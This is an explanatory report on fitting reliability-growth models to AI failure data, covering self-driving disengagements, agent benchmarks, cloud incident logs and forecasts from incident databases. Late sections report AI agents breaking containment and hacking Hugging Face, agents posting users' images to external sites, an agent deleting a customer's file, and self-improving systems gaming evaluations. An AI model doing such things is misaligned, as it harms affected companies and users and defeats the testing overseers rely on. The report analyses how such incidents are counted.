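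A company can reasonably use a model to decide whether to continue testing, because the decision may need only a short forecast of the same testing process. Suppose another week of testing costs £20,000 and a model predicts that it will find four faults. The company would pay £5,000 per fault, which it can compare with the cost of leaving those faults for customers to find. Jones accepts this use, and a company can easily check the forecasts by comparing each one with the number of faults testers find that week. The calculation is least reliable just after a large change to the code or the tests, when the previous weeks are a poor guide to the next one.

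## Growth models applied to self-driving cars and machine learning, 2019 to 2026

To fit a growth model to an AI system, an analyst needs a record of its failures and of how much people used it. Companies rarely publish both. Self-driving cars were the main exception, because California required companies testing them to report every "disengagement" and the miles each car drove.

### What a disengagement measures

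A disengagement is a switch from autonomous to manual driving during a test. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies had to report one when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

Disengagements happen often enough to model, but they are a poor measure of danger. Some are only precautions, and a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Dangerous behavior that the driver doesn't react to isn't counted. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that drivers who come to trust an improving system may become less able to take over when they need to. They also warn that judging companies by disengagements per mile encourages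 them to improve that figure instead of safety.

The disengagement reports covered only cars on a testing permit, which came to do a small part of the driving. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers. In late 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after some drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Those cars were in public service, so disengagement reports would not have covered them.

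California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure, hard braking by test cars, and any driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue by itself. They must also report total miles for both test cars and cars in service. These events are closer to real failures than the disengagements used in all the published studies, and with the mileage they could eventually support better growth models.

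### Forecasts for Waymo

Zhao and colleagues treated each of the 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months as a failure followed by an attempted fix. They used eight growth models to predict the median number of miles to the next disengagement. They scored all eight with u-plots and likelihood ratios rather than trusting any of them in advance.

Most of the models were biased. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall were too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto had the best u-plot. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their predictions closer together, although it made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models predicted about equally well and better than recalibrated Goel–Okumoto, which was still an optimistic outlier. The four models' best estimate of the median was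 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

That estimate looks reasonable. Waymo averaged one disengagement per 12,100 miles from December 2017 to November 2019, which overlaps the end of this record. If that rate were constant, the median distance between disengagements would be about 8,400 miles.

The u-plots are weaker evidence than a sample of 528 would normally be, because Waymo's record contained only monthly totals. To obtain individual intervals, Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points within its mileage, and they repeated this to check that their results did not depend on a single placement. But every repetition spread the disengagements randomly within the month, and real ones may come in clusters.

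For example, suppose the cars drive 50,000 miles in a month and have ten disengagements. The first comes after 30,000 miles, and the other nine follow at intervals of 50 miles because of confusing roadworks. If a model has predicted exponential intervals with a mean of 5,000 miles, one u-value is nearly 1 and the other nine are about 0.01. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.89, so the model clearly fails. If the disengagements are instead placed at random within the month, the ten intervals average roughly 5,000 miles and vary much as exponential intervals do, so the model would probably pass.

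The u-plot therefore can't show whether the models predicted the right spread of intervals within a month. It can still show whether they followed the average rate from month to month, so the finding that Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic still holds. Random placement also gives the models a little information from the future. If most of a month's failures came in its last week, random placement puts some of them in the first week, where the model can use them to predict the rest of the month.

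### Individual cars

From December 2017, companies had to report the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, used the next 24 months of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox to model each car separately. In their model, car i has a failure rate on day t of

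λ(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the distance that the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles. All of a company's cars share the same λ(t), and a parked car has a failure rate of zero. The companies still reported mileage by month, so the model spreads each car's monthly miles evenly over the days.

Hong and colleagues fitted three formulas for λ(t) (Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. Using the best formula for each company, they found falling disengagement rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. For Zoox, the Musa–Okumoto curve was flat at about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles.

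The evidence of improvement was less clear for Waymo than for Cruise. The three formulas fitted Waymo's data almost equally well, and the flexible curve fitted much better than any of them, which suggests that the disengagement rate did not simply decline. Even the best-fitting formula, Gompertz, with the constants that Hong and colleagues estimated, gives a rate that rises from about 0.076 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.094 after eight months, then falls to 0.056 by the end.

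### The 2026 analysis

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the expected number in month t is

miles × e^(α + βt).

The constant α sets each company's starting rate of disengagements per mile, and β sets the trend in that rate. If β is negative, the rate falls by a fixed percentage each month. Unlike most growth models, this one can also describe a rising rate.

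The table gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the estimates and standard errors that Pan and colleagues report:

| | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range | Excess variation, φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% | 2.99 |
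| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% | 1.12 |

Ranking the companies by raw counts would have been misleading, because Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Waymo drove 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove fewer than 100,000.

The disengagement rate fell clearly at Cruise and Pony AI, by an estimated 80% or so at Cruise and about 97% at Pony AI from the first month to the last. Pony AI's figure needs some caution because Hong and colleagues found that all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate looks flat, but its record is too short to rule out a large rise or fall.

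### Why Waymo's trend disappears

Waymo's estimated trend amounts to a fall of nearly 40% over the two years. A fall that large could occur by chance, without any real improvement, if the monthly counts normally vary enough.

In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its expected value. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so chance should typically move a month's count by about three. To check this, Pan and colleagues took the difference between the actual and expected count for each month, squared it and divided by the expected count. A month with 15 disengagements instead of 9 scores 36/9, or 4. The average score, with a small adjustment for the fitted constants, is φ, which should be close to 1 for a Poisson process. It was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox but 2.03 for Waymo.

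Waymo's disengagement counts had about twice the variance expected under the Poisson model (φ ≈ 2). Clustered disengagements provide less evidence about a trend than independent ones, so Waymo's 224 disengagements are equivalent to only about 110 independent ones.

Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error of each β by √φ. Waymo's β was −0.021, and its standard error rose from 0.011 to 0.016. The correction raised the estimated chance that a company with no trend would show a slope at least this steep, in either direction, from about 6% to about 19%. The estimate of β did not change, so Waymo may well have improved, but these data can't establish it. Pan and colleagues concluded that it was more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

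The correction accounts for the extra variation but does not identify its cause. Something that affected the whole fleet in certain months, such as new software or new routes, seems more likely than a few unreliable cars. Unreliable cars were probably not the cause because Hong and colleagues found almost no difference in failure rates between cars of the same company, although with fewer than two disengagements per Waymo car, they could have missed a modest difference.

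A change of routes can also hide real improvement. Suppose a fleet has 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles in suburbs and 0.20 in city centres, and does 20% of its driving in city centres, for an overall rate of 0.08. If better software cuts both rates by a quarter while the city share doubles to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.0825, and a model that uses only total miles shows no improvement.

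Neither Hong and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested their models by forecasting later disengagements. Their results describe how the disengagement rate changed over two years, so Zhao and colleagues' scores are better evidence about forecasting.

### An image classifier under attack

*Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (2025), by Faddi and colleagues, applies growth models to a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. According to Pan and colleagues, Faddi's team altered the photographs slightly to make the network misclassify them, then retrained it and counted its mistakes as training continued. One of the two attacks they used alters every pixel in a single step, and the other takes many smaller steps and is usually harder to resist.

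A conventional growth model would use only the number of mistakes in each round. Faddi and colleagues also included the strength of the attack, the mix of the two attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of examples. These additions helped the models follow the number of mistakes. Without them, a drop in mistakes caused by a weaker attack could look like an improvement in the network.

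The network's accuracy could drop under a new attack and recover with further training. Most growth models cannot represent this pattern, so Faddi and colleagues also modelled how performance fell and recovered from one round to the next.

The experiment had a clear definition of failure and a known number of test images, unlike most records of AI failures. But the attacks were designed to cause mistakes, so the failure rate applies only to attacks of the same kind and strength. Ordinary users would see a different rate, which can't be calculated from this experiment.

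### What counts as a fix

A programmer usually fixes a fault in conventional software by changing a few lines. Some repairs to AI systems are similarly limited. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools) deletes a customer's file, its developers can block it from deleting files without permission. The agent's other behaviour stays much the same, so the old failure record is still relevant.

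Retraining is different because it changes many of the network's weights at once. It may correct the mistake that prompted it, leave it uncorrected, or cause new mistakes on inputs the network used to handle correctly. The network has no obvious list of N separate faults to remove one by one, so the Jelinski–Moranda model describes it poorly. The Littlewood–Verrall model fits better because it allows for harmful changes. Its assumption that each new failure rate is independent of the last is also more plausible for a retrained network than for a program with one repaired line.

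If developers replace a machine-learning model with an entirely new one, the old model's record is mainly evidence of how good their products tend to be. It seems safest to start a new data series and use the old results only as a prior. An assessor who believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one could apply conservative Bayesian inference.

Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retained change, including those a system makes to itself, as a repair to a numbered version, then comparing the failure rate before and after. This is sound advice, but the comparison can require a lot of operating data. For example, an agent might fail 10 times in 1,000 tasks and, after retraining, 5 times in the next 1,000. If the retraining had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. If the agent instead failed 100 times in 10,000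 tasks and then 50 times in the next 10,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A company that releases a new version every few weeks may never observe enough failures in any one version to make the comparison.

A series can also break without a new version, for example if someone renames a database field or connects the agent to a different tool, and tasks that used to work begin to fail. Pan and colleagues therefore want failure logs to record the tools, data, permissions and memory settings along with the model version.

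### Reliability of a fixed language model

Estimating the reliability of one fixed version of a language model is a simpler problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks.

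A language model's failure rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks it is given. If a model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 5% of legal ones, a user whose tasks are 80% coding and 20% legal has about a 70% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure. If the proportions are reversed, the chance is about 42%. A benchmark score applies only to the benchmark's own mix of tasks.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as particular programming languages. Results in one programming language help estimate reliability in another, but coding results do not affect the estimate for law. The analyst specifies a set of plausible priors rather than a single one, updates all of them with the test results and reports the range of answers. This approach is known as imprecise probability.

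In a much simplified example, a language model fails on 2 of 100 test tasks. Before the test, one analyst treated all failure probabilities as equally plausible, and another expected about one failure in 100. After it, the first puts the chance of 20 further tasks without failure at 58%, and the second puts it at 75%. If the model had failed on 20 of 1,000 tasks instead, their answers would have been about 66% and 68%. A wide range between the answers means that the prediction still depends heavily on prior opinion.

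The method assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. That suits a chatbot answering separate questions but not an agent, which may save a mistaken fact and then fail on every later task that relies on it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such uses.

Other researchers have modelled dependence directly. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied how long a language model under pressure from a user keeps giving consistent answers, measuring exposure in conversational turns. According to Pan and colleagues, the study found that a sudden shift in the conversation's meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer, and that its models could give a warning before the first one. In *Reliability Modeling for Perception Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Fenglian Pan and colleagues injected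 errors into a simulated car. A model in which an error in one part could trigger errors in another worked better than models that treated the parts as independent.

### Capability and reliability in agents

An agent can become more capable without becoming more dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 simulated customer service tasks, five times each. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

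Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but a combined reliability score improved only moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the others. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately and broke rules less often. On the general tasks, however, they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Many were still sensitive to a simple rewording of the task.

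One part of the score is consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while another has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both have the same accuracy, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to avoid, while users of the second have to check every result, because a task that worked four times may fail the fifth.

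Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a different sense from growth models, in which reliability grows whenever the failure rate falls. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds 70% of the time, it fails less often, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.16. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so the small gains mean that the remaining failures were still hard to predict, even if there were fewer of them.

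The 15 models also don't form the usual kind of failure record, because they are separate products from three companies, tested on fixed tasks. To measure reliability growth in use, a company would have to count failures per task on work of similar difficulty. Otherwise a more capable agent may look less reliable because people give it harder work. Suppose users give an agent only short tasks, and it fails on 5% of them. Its successor fails on 3% of short tasks and 15% of long ones. If users give the successor equal numbers of each, the logged failure rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though the successor is more reliable on short tasks.

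Pan and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible, because a self-improving system may raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation. The test results would then appear to show growth without any benefit to users. They found no long-term field record of agent failures that included exposure and enough detail to fit these models.

### Incident logs from cloud services

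Companies that run language models for customers keep detailed logs of service failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the number of incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period.

As with open-source bug reports, the rise in incidents does not by itself show that reliability fell, because use also grew enormously. Incidents per request fell by 90% if use increased a hundredfold, but rose fivefold if use only doubled. Microsoft's policy was to withhold the actual number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

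Changes in detection can also distort a trend. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 14% for other cloud services, so better monitoring could raise the count even if the service stayed the same. Only 14.5% of the generative AI incidents involved invalid output. The rest were slow or degraded service and failed deployments.

The logs also show that engineers often resolved incidents without repairing the underlying fault. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers working under time pressure often preferred to return to an earlier version. The fault then remained in the new version and could cause another failure when the company released that version again. A growth model that treated every resolved incident as a removed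 fault would overestimate reliability.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) found a similar pattern in 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% came from failures in the software that runs the language models, and many of those were timeouts. Only about 28% of all incidents needed an urgent software fix. Engineers resolved many of the others by redirecting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity.

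Timeouts are hard to model with a growth model even when the number of requests is known. A service that easily handles a million requests over a day may fail on thousands of them if they all arrive within an hour. Adding machines lowers the failure rate and a surge in demand raises it, even though the faults in the software stay the same. An analyst would need to record how close the service was to its capacity as well as the number of requests.

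## Forecasts from AI incident reports, 2020 to 2026

Most companies don't publish how often their AI systems fail, so outsiders depend largely on news stories. Several organisations collect these stories, and one team has used the yearly totals to forecast the number of incidents up to 2030.

### How editors turn news into counts

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what qualifies. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the same harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts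 itself down, or if a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on.

When a second newspaper covers an incident, or a victim sues, editors add the new article to the existing record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes cases that are hard to separate into incidents. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families who claimed childcare benefits. The database has one record for the whole scandal, although each family's case could have been a separate incident. Another record covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

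One system can cause many similar incidents, so the AI Incident Database introduced "variants", which editors can group under the first known case. A growth model needs these repeated failures, but the main count may not include them. The main count can also include the same events more than once, because editors may keep a record of a whole campaign alongside records of individual events within it.

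The counts also depend on what journalists cover and when editors find it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and high-profile incidents. It took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. Some entries are added years late. In September 2026 the database added a case that a local television station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years may change, and that the true number of incidents is probably higher.

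MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the database by cause and type of risk. It also rates severity, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 kinds of harm with five levels each. The classifications agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. A category's share can fall because other categories grow faster, so this decline doesn't show that AI systems became more robust.

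### The latest counts and reporting rules

Other public records use different methods. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories in several languages. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories and academic demonstrations, for events involving AI agents. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI.

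| Record | Latest counts |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026 |
| AI Hacking Incidents | 5 attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November |

In 2025, the OECD monitor's monthly average was about 11 times that of the AI Incident Database. Both counts are rising, but the gap between them shows that the totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected.

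Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government, and the EU's AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents". According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. If authorities publish these reports, public incident counts could rise without any change in how often AI systems fail.

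### A forecast to 2030

Most publications about these databases only describe past counts. One team, whose project began at a forecasting hackathon, made forecasts by fitting a Poisson model to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals. In the model, the expected total grows by a roughly constant percentage each year, but the growth rate changes in 2021. The team gave recent years more weight. A second model divides each total among seven types of risk. The team then simulated many possible futures to obtain 90% ranges.

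To test the model, the team forecast each of three years using only the totals for earlier years. It compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth:

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | wrong by about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 14.3% for the baseline. The baseline was closer in two of the three years, but it missed most of the jump in 2024. The test was probably a little easier than real forecasting, because the totals for earlier years would have included incidents that editors added later.

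The team widened the model's 90% ranges until all three recorded totals fell within them. A narrower setting missed the 2023 total. Even without this adjustment, three successes would be weak evidence, because three ranges that each had only a 70% chance of containing the recorded total would all do so about a third of the time.

The model predicts 302 incidents in 2025, 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, with a range of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase from the 2024 total of 215, but the increase from the model's prediction for 2025 is 4- to 8-fold.

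Stanford HAI later counted 362 incidents for 2025. Its count for 2024 was also higher than the team's, 233 instead of 215, so comparing growth is fairer than comparing totals. The model predicted a 40% rise, but Stanford HAI's counts rose 55%. The forecast was too low again, as it had been in all three test years, even though the team already had data for part of 2025.

The forecast for 2030 is much less certain than these one-year tests suggest, because errors in the growth rate compound. If incidents grow by 25% a year from 362, there will be about 1,100 in 2030, and if they keep growing by 55% a year, there will be about 3,200. Both figures are outside the 90% range. The model also prevents the forecast totals from falling, so the direction of the trend is partly an assumption.

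### Why reports can rise while reliability improves

The number of failures that reach a database depends on three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures noticed and reported.

Here a report means one reported failure, however many articles describe it. Suppose people use an AI system a million times one year and ten million times a few years later:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
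|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | one per 10,000 uses | one per 50,000 uses |
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadruple even though the system has become five times as reliable, because use has grown tenfold and people report twice as large a share of the failures.

The rise from 233 incidents to 362 is just as ambiguous. If the share of incidents that were reported stayed the same, incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if the use of AI doubled in 2025, but risen by 29% if it grew by 20%.

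If every report described a real failure, knowing the exposure would give a minimum failure rate. In the later year of the example, 40 reports from ten million uses mean at least one failure per 250,000 uses. The true rate in the example is five times that minimum. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and setting one requires some knowledge of how many failures went unreported.

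The number of undisclosed incidents may be very large. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that there were at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The Agent Incident Registry had 487 records at about that time. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that a modest change in what companies disclose could affect the number of recorded incidents far more than any change in reliability.

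### Incident reports compared with a failure record

Musa's System 1 record covers a single program, whereas incident databases cover thousands of different products and uses. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. An analyst could try to select the incidents that involve one product, but reports often don't identify the product. In AI Hacking Incidents, 170 of the 289 entries don't name the AI model.

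Many incidents are not failures in the sense a growth model requires. When a criminal uses an image generator to impersonate someone, the generator may be working as its developers intended. In the forecasting team's data, the total rose by 66 incidents between 2023 and 2024. Malicious use accounted for 44 of that increase, and the category that includes AI system failures for only 6. The forecast of the total is therefore largely a forecast of how often people will be noticed misusing AI. The database also leaves out the many failures that harm nobody.

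No public incident database records how much the systems it covers are used, so Kumar and colleagues can calculate what share of their records involved actual harm, but not how likely an agent is to cause harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but this share depends heavily on how the cases came to light. Across the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities involved harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if people were no safer.

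A growth model also assumes that programmers try to fix the fault after each failure. The AI Incident Database lists responses to some incidents, but a response can be a lawsuit or compensation, which leaves the system unchanged. A fix may reach only one company's product, and a scam that uses a fake video may not involve a fault in the software.

Incidents and their disclosure are not independent either. OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 14 August, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta had all published accounts of problems in their own cybersecurity evaluations. Without the first case to prompt companies to check their records, some of these accounts would probably have appeared later or not at all. A Poisson model would treat each account in such a cluster as separate evidence that incidents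 were becoming more common.

Finally, reporting would have to stay steady, or change in a way someone could measure. The forecasting team notes that one person compiled half of the AI Incident Database's reports, so a change in that person's workload could alter the trend. Aviation has a similar problem. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says its voluntary safety reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

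A company's own logs could meet most of these conditions for one product. A public incident database doesn't reliably meet any of them.

### One incident or 700 failures?

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much a total can depend on the counting unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the whole event in one record. The OECD monitor has at least two entries: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which dates the attack to 11–13 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which dates it to 22 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, and Fortune (2026) later reported 17,600 actions,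 most of which failed.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | at least 2 |
| Articles and statements attached to the AI Incident Database's record | 12 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Actions the agents took | about 17,600 |

The attacks could be counted as one incident because the agents shared information, took part in the same evaluation and attacked the same company. A single improvement to the test environment might have stopped them all. Kumar and colleagues similarly give each campaign one record, however many parts it has.

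The argument for counting 700 failures is that each agent did something it was not supposed to do. A developer who wants to know how likely an agent is to join an attack learns much more from 700 agents joining than from one, but a record that counts each case as one incident doesn't show the difference.

Both counts can be correct. Forecasters who want to predict how often companies will suffer such break-ins should count this as one incident. To predict how individual agents will behave, they should count the agents that took part, and they also need to know how many had the chance to join but didn't.

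In either case, treating the 700 agents as independent failures would be a serious mistake, because one attack counts as only one event when estimating a trend in break-ins. Suppose break-ins follow a Poisson process and each involves exactly 700 agents. If the expected number of break-ins is m, the expected number of agents is 700m and the variance is 700² × m, which is 700 times the mean. For Waymo's disengagements, the variance is only about twice the mean.

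The AI Incident Database doesn't always combine related events. It has one record for 53 instances in which OpenAI agents posted ChatGPT users' images to external sites, but separate records for Anthropic's evaluation incidents. Either choice can be reasonable for someone looking up a case, but an analyst who adds up the records will count some groups of incidents as one and count others individually.

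### Scoring a forecast of reports

An analyst can still test whether a forecast predicts the number of reports well. The u-plot needs a small change for counts, because a single whole number can have a substantial probability. The usual method is to add the predicted probability of any smaller count to a random fraction of the predicted probability of the count that occurred. Under a Poisson forecast with a mean of 2, the probability of no reports is 0.14 and the probability of exactly one is 0.27. If one report arrives, the u-value is a random number between 0.14 and 0.41. The analyst then plots the u-values as for failure times.

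For large counts the random part hardly matters, and an analyst can add half the probability of the observed count instead. Plain Poisson distributions around the hackathon model's forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 give u-values of about 0.77, 0.99 and 0.78. All three are high because more incidents occurred than the model predicted. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.77, just above the 5% limit of 0.71 for three values. These Poisson forecasts therefore seem too narrow, too low on average, or both. The team's simulations allowed for more variation than a plain Poisson distribution does.

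Prequential likelihood is simpler for counts, because a count has a probability instead of a density. If each forecast is treated as the mean of a Poisson distribution, the likelihood ratio after two years is about 6 to 1 in favor of the baseline. The final ratio is about 630 to 1 in favor of the model, entirely because its forecast for 2024 was much better than the baseline's. That ratio is too high if real counts vary more than Poisson counts. The model's errors suggest a variance about 2.7 times the mean, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 11 to 1.

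With more years of data, these scores could show convincingly that a model predicts reports well. They still couldn't show that it had the failure rate right. Here are four situations in which reports double every year:

| Use | Failure rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Double |
| Quadruples | Halves | Unchanged | Double |
| Unchanged | Doubles | Unchanged | Double |
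| Unchanged | Unchanged | Doubles | Double |

If the same counts occur, a forecast that reports will double gets the same u-values and likelihood in all four cases. If failures follow a Poisson process and people report each one independently with the same probability, the reports also follow a Poisson process, whose mean is the product of exposure, failure rate and the share of failures reported. These three quantities affect the likelihood only through their product, so even a long record of accurate forecasts could not separate them. Recalibration has the same limit, since it would correct only the predicted number of reports.

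Pan and colleagues conclude that incident narratives can be used to classify failures and their causes, but not to estimate failure rates. The forecasting team argues that predicted totals can help regulators plan their capacity and decide which risks to examine first. It acknowledges that its forecasts cover recorded incidents, not all AI harm.

These positions are partly compatible. An organisation that has to read and classify every report can plan its staffing from the number of reports it expects, without knowing the failure rate. If the database received 1,902 incidents in 2030, its editors would have about five times as much work as in 2025. Report counts are less useful for choosing which risks to prioritise, because the fastest-growing category may simply be the one that journalists have started to cover. The team suggests using media coverage to estimate exposure, but coverage seems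 a better measure of attention than of use.

### Records that would make failure rates measurable

Pan and colleagues want companies to define in advance what counts as a failure and to log each one with the amount of use, measured for example in hours of work on tasks or calls to software tools. The log should also record any later repair. With such records, an analyst could use the methods that produced mileage-adjusted rates for self-driving cars.

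If some failures are missing from the log, the analyst also needs to estimate their share. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% were reported to the US aviation authority. At that share, 910 reports would mean about 1,000 collisions, which the analyst could divide by the number of flights to estimate the collision rate.

A common way to estimate missing cases is to compare two lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80 and 40 appear on both, the second list contains 40% of the incidents on the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, there were 200 in total. This works only if the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers might share 60 incidents, which would lower the estimate to 133 even though the true number was the same. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates from 602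 candidate records, and they warn that the overlap can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

A random sample of ordinary use would be more reliable. Suppose independent reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and find 20 failures, of which 3 also appear in the company's incident reports. The failure rate is then about one per 500 tasks, with a 95% range of roughly one per 320 to one per 820. About 15% of the failures were reported, although three cases are too few for a precise figure.

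Sampling is less useful for rare failures. If a system fails once per 50,000 tasks, a review of 10,000 tasks has an 82% chance of finding no failures. To measure such a rate, a company would need either to have reviewers check far more tasks, or to detect nearly every serious failure automatically and count all the tasks the system performed.
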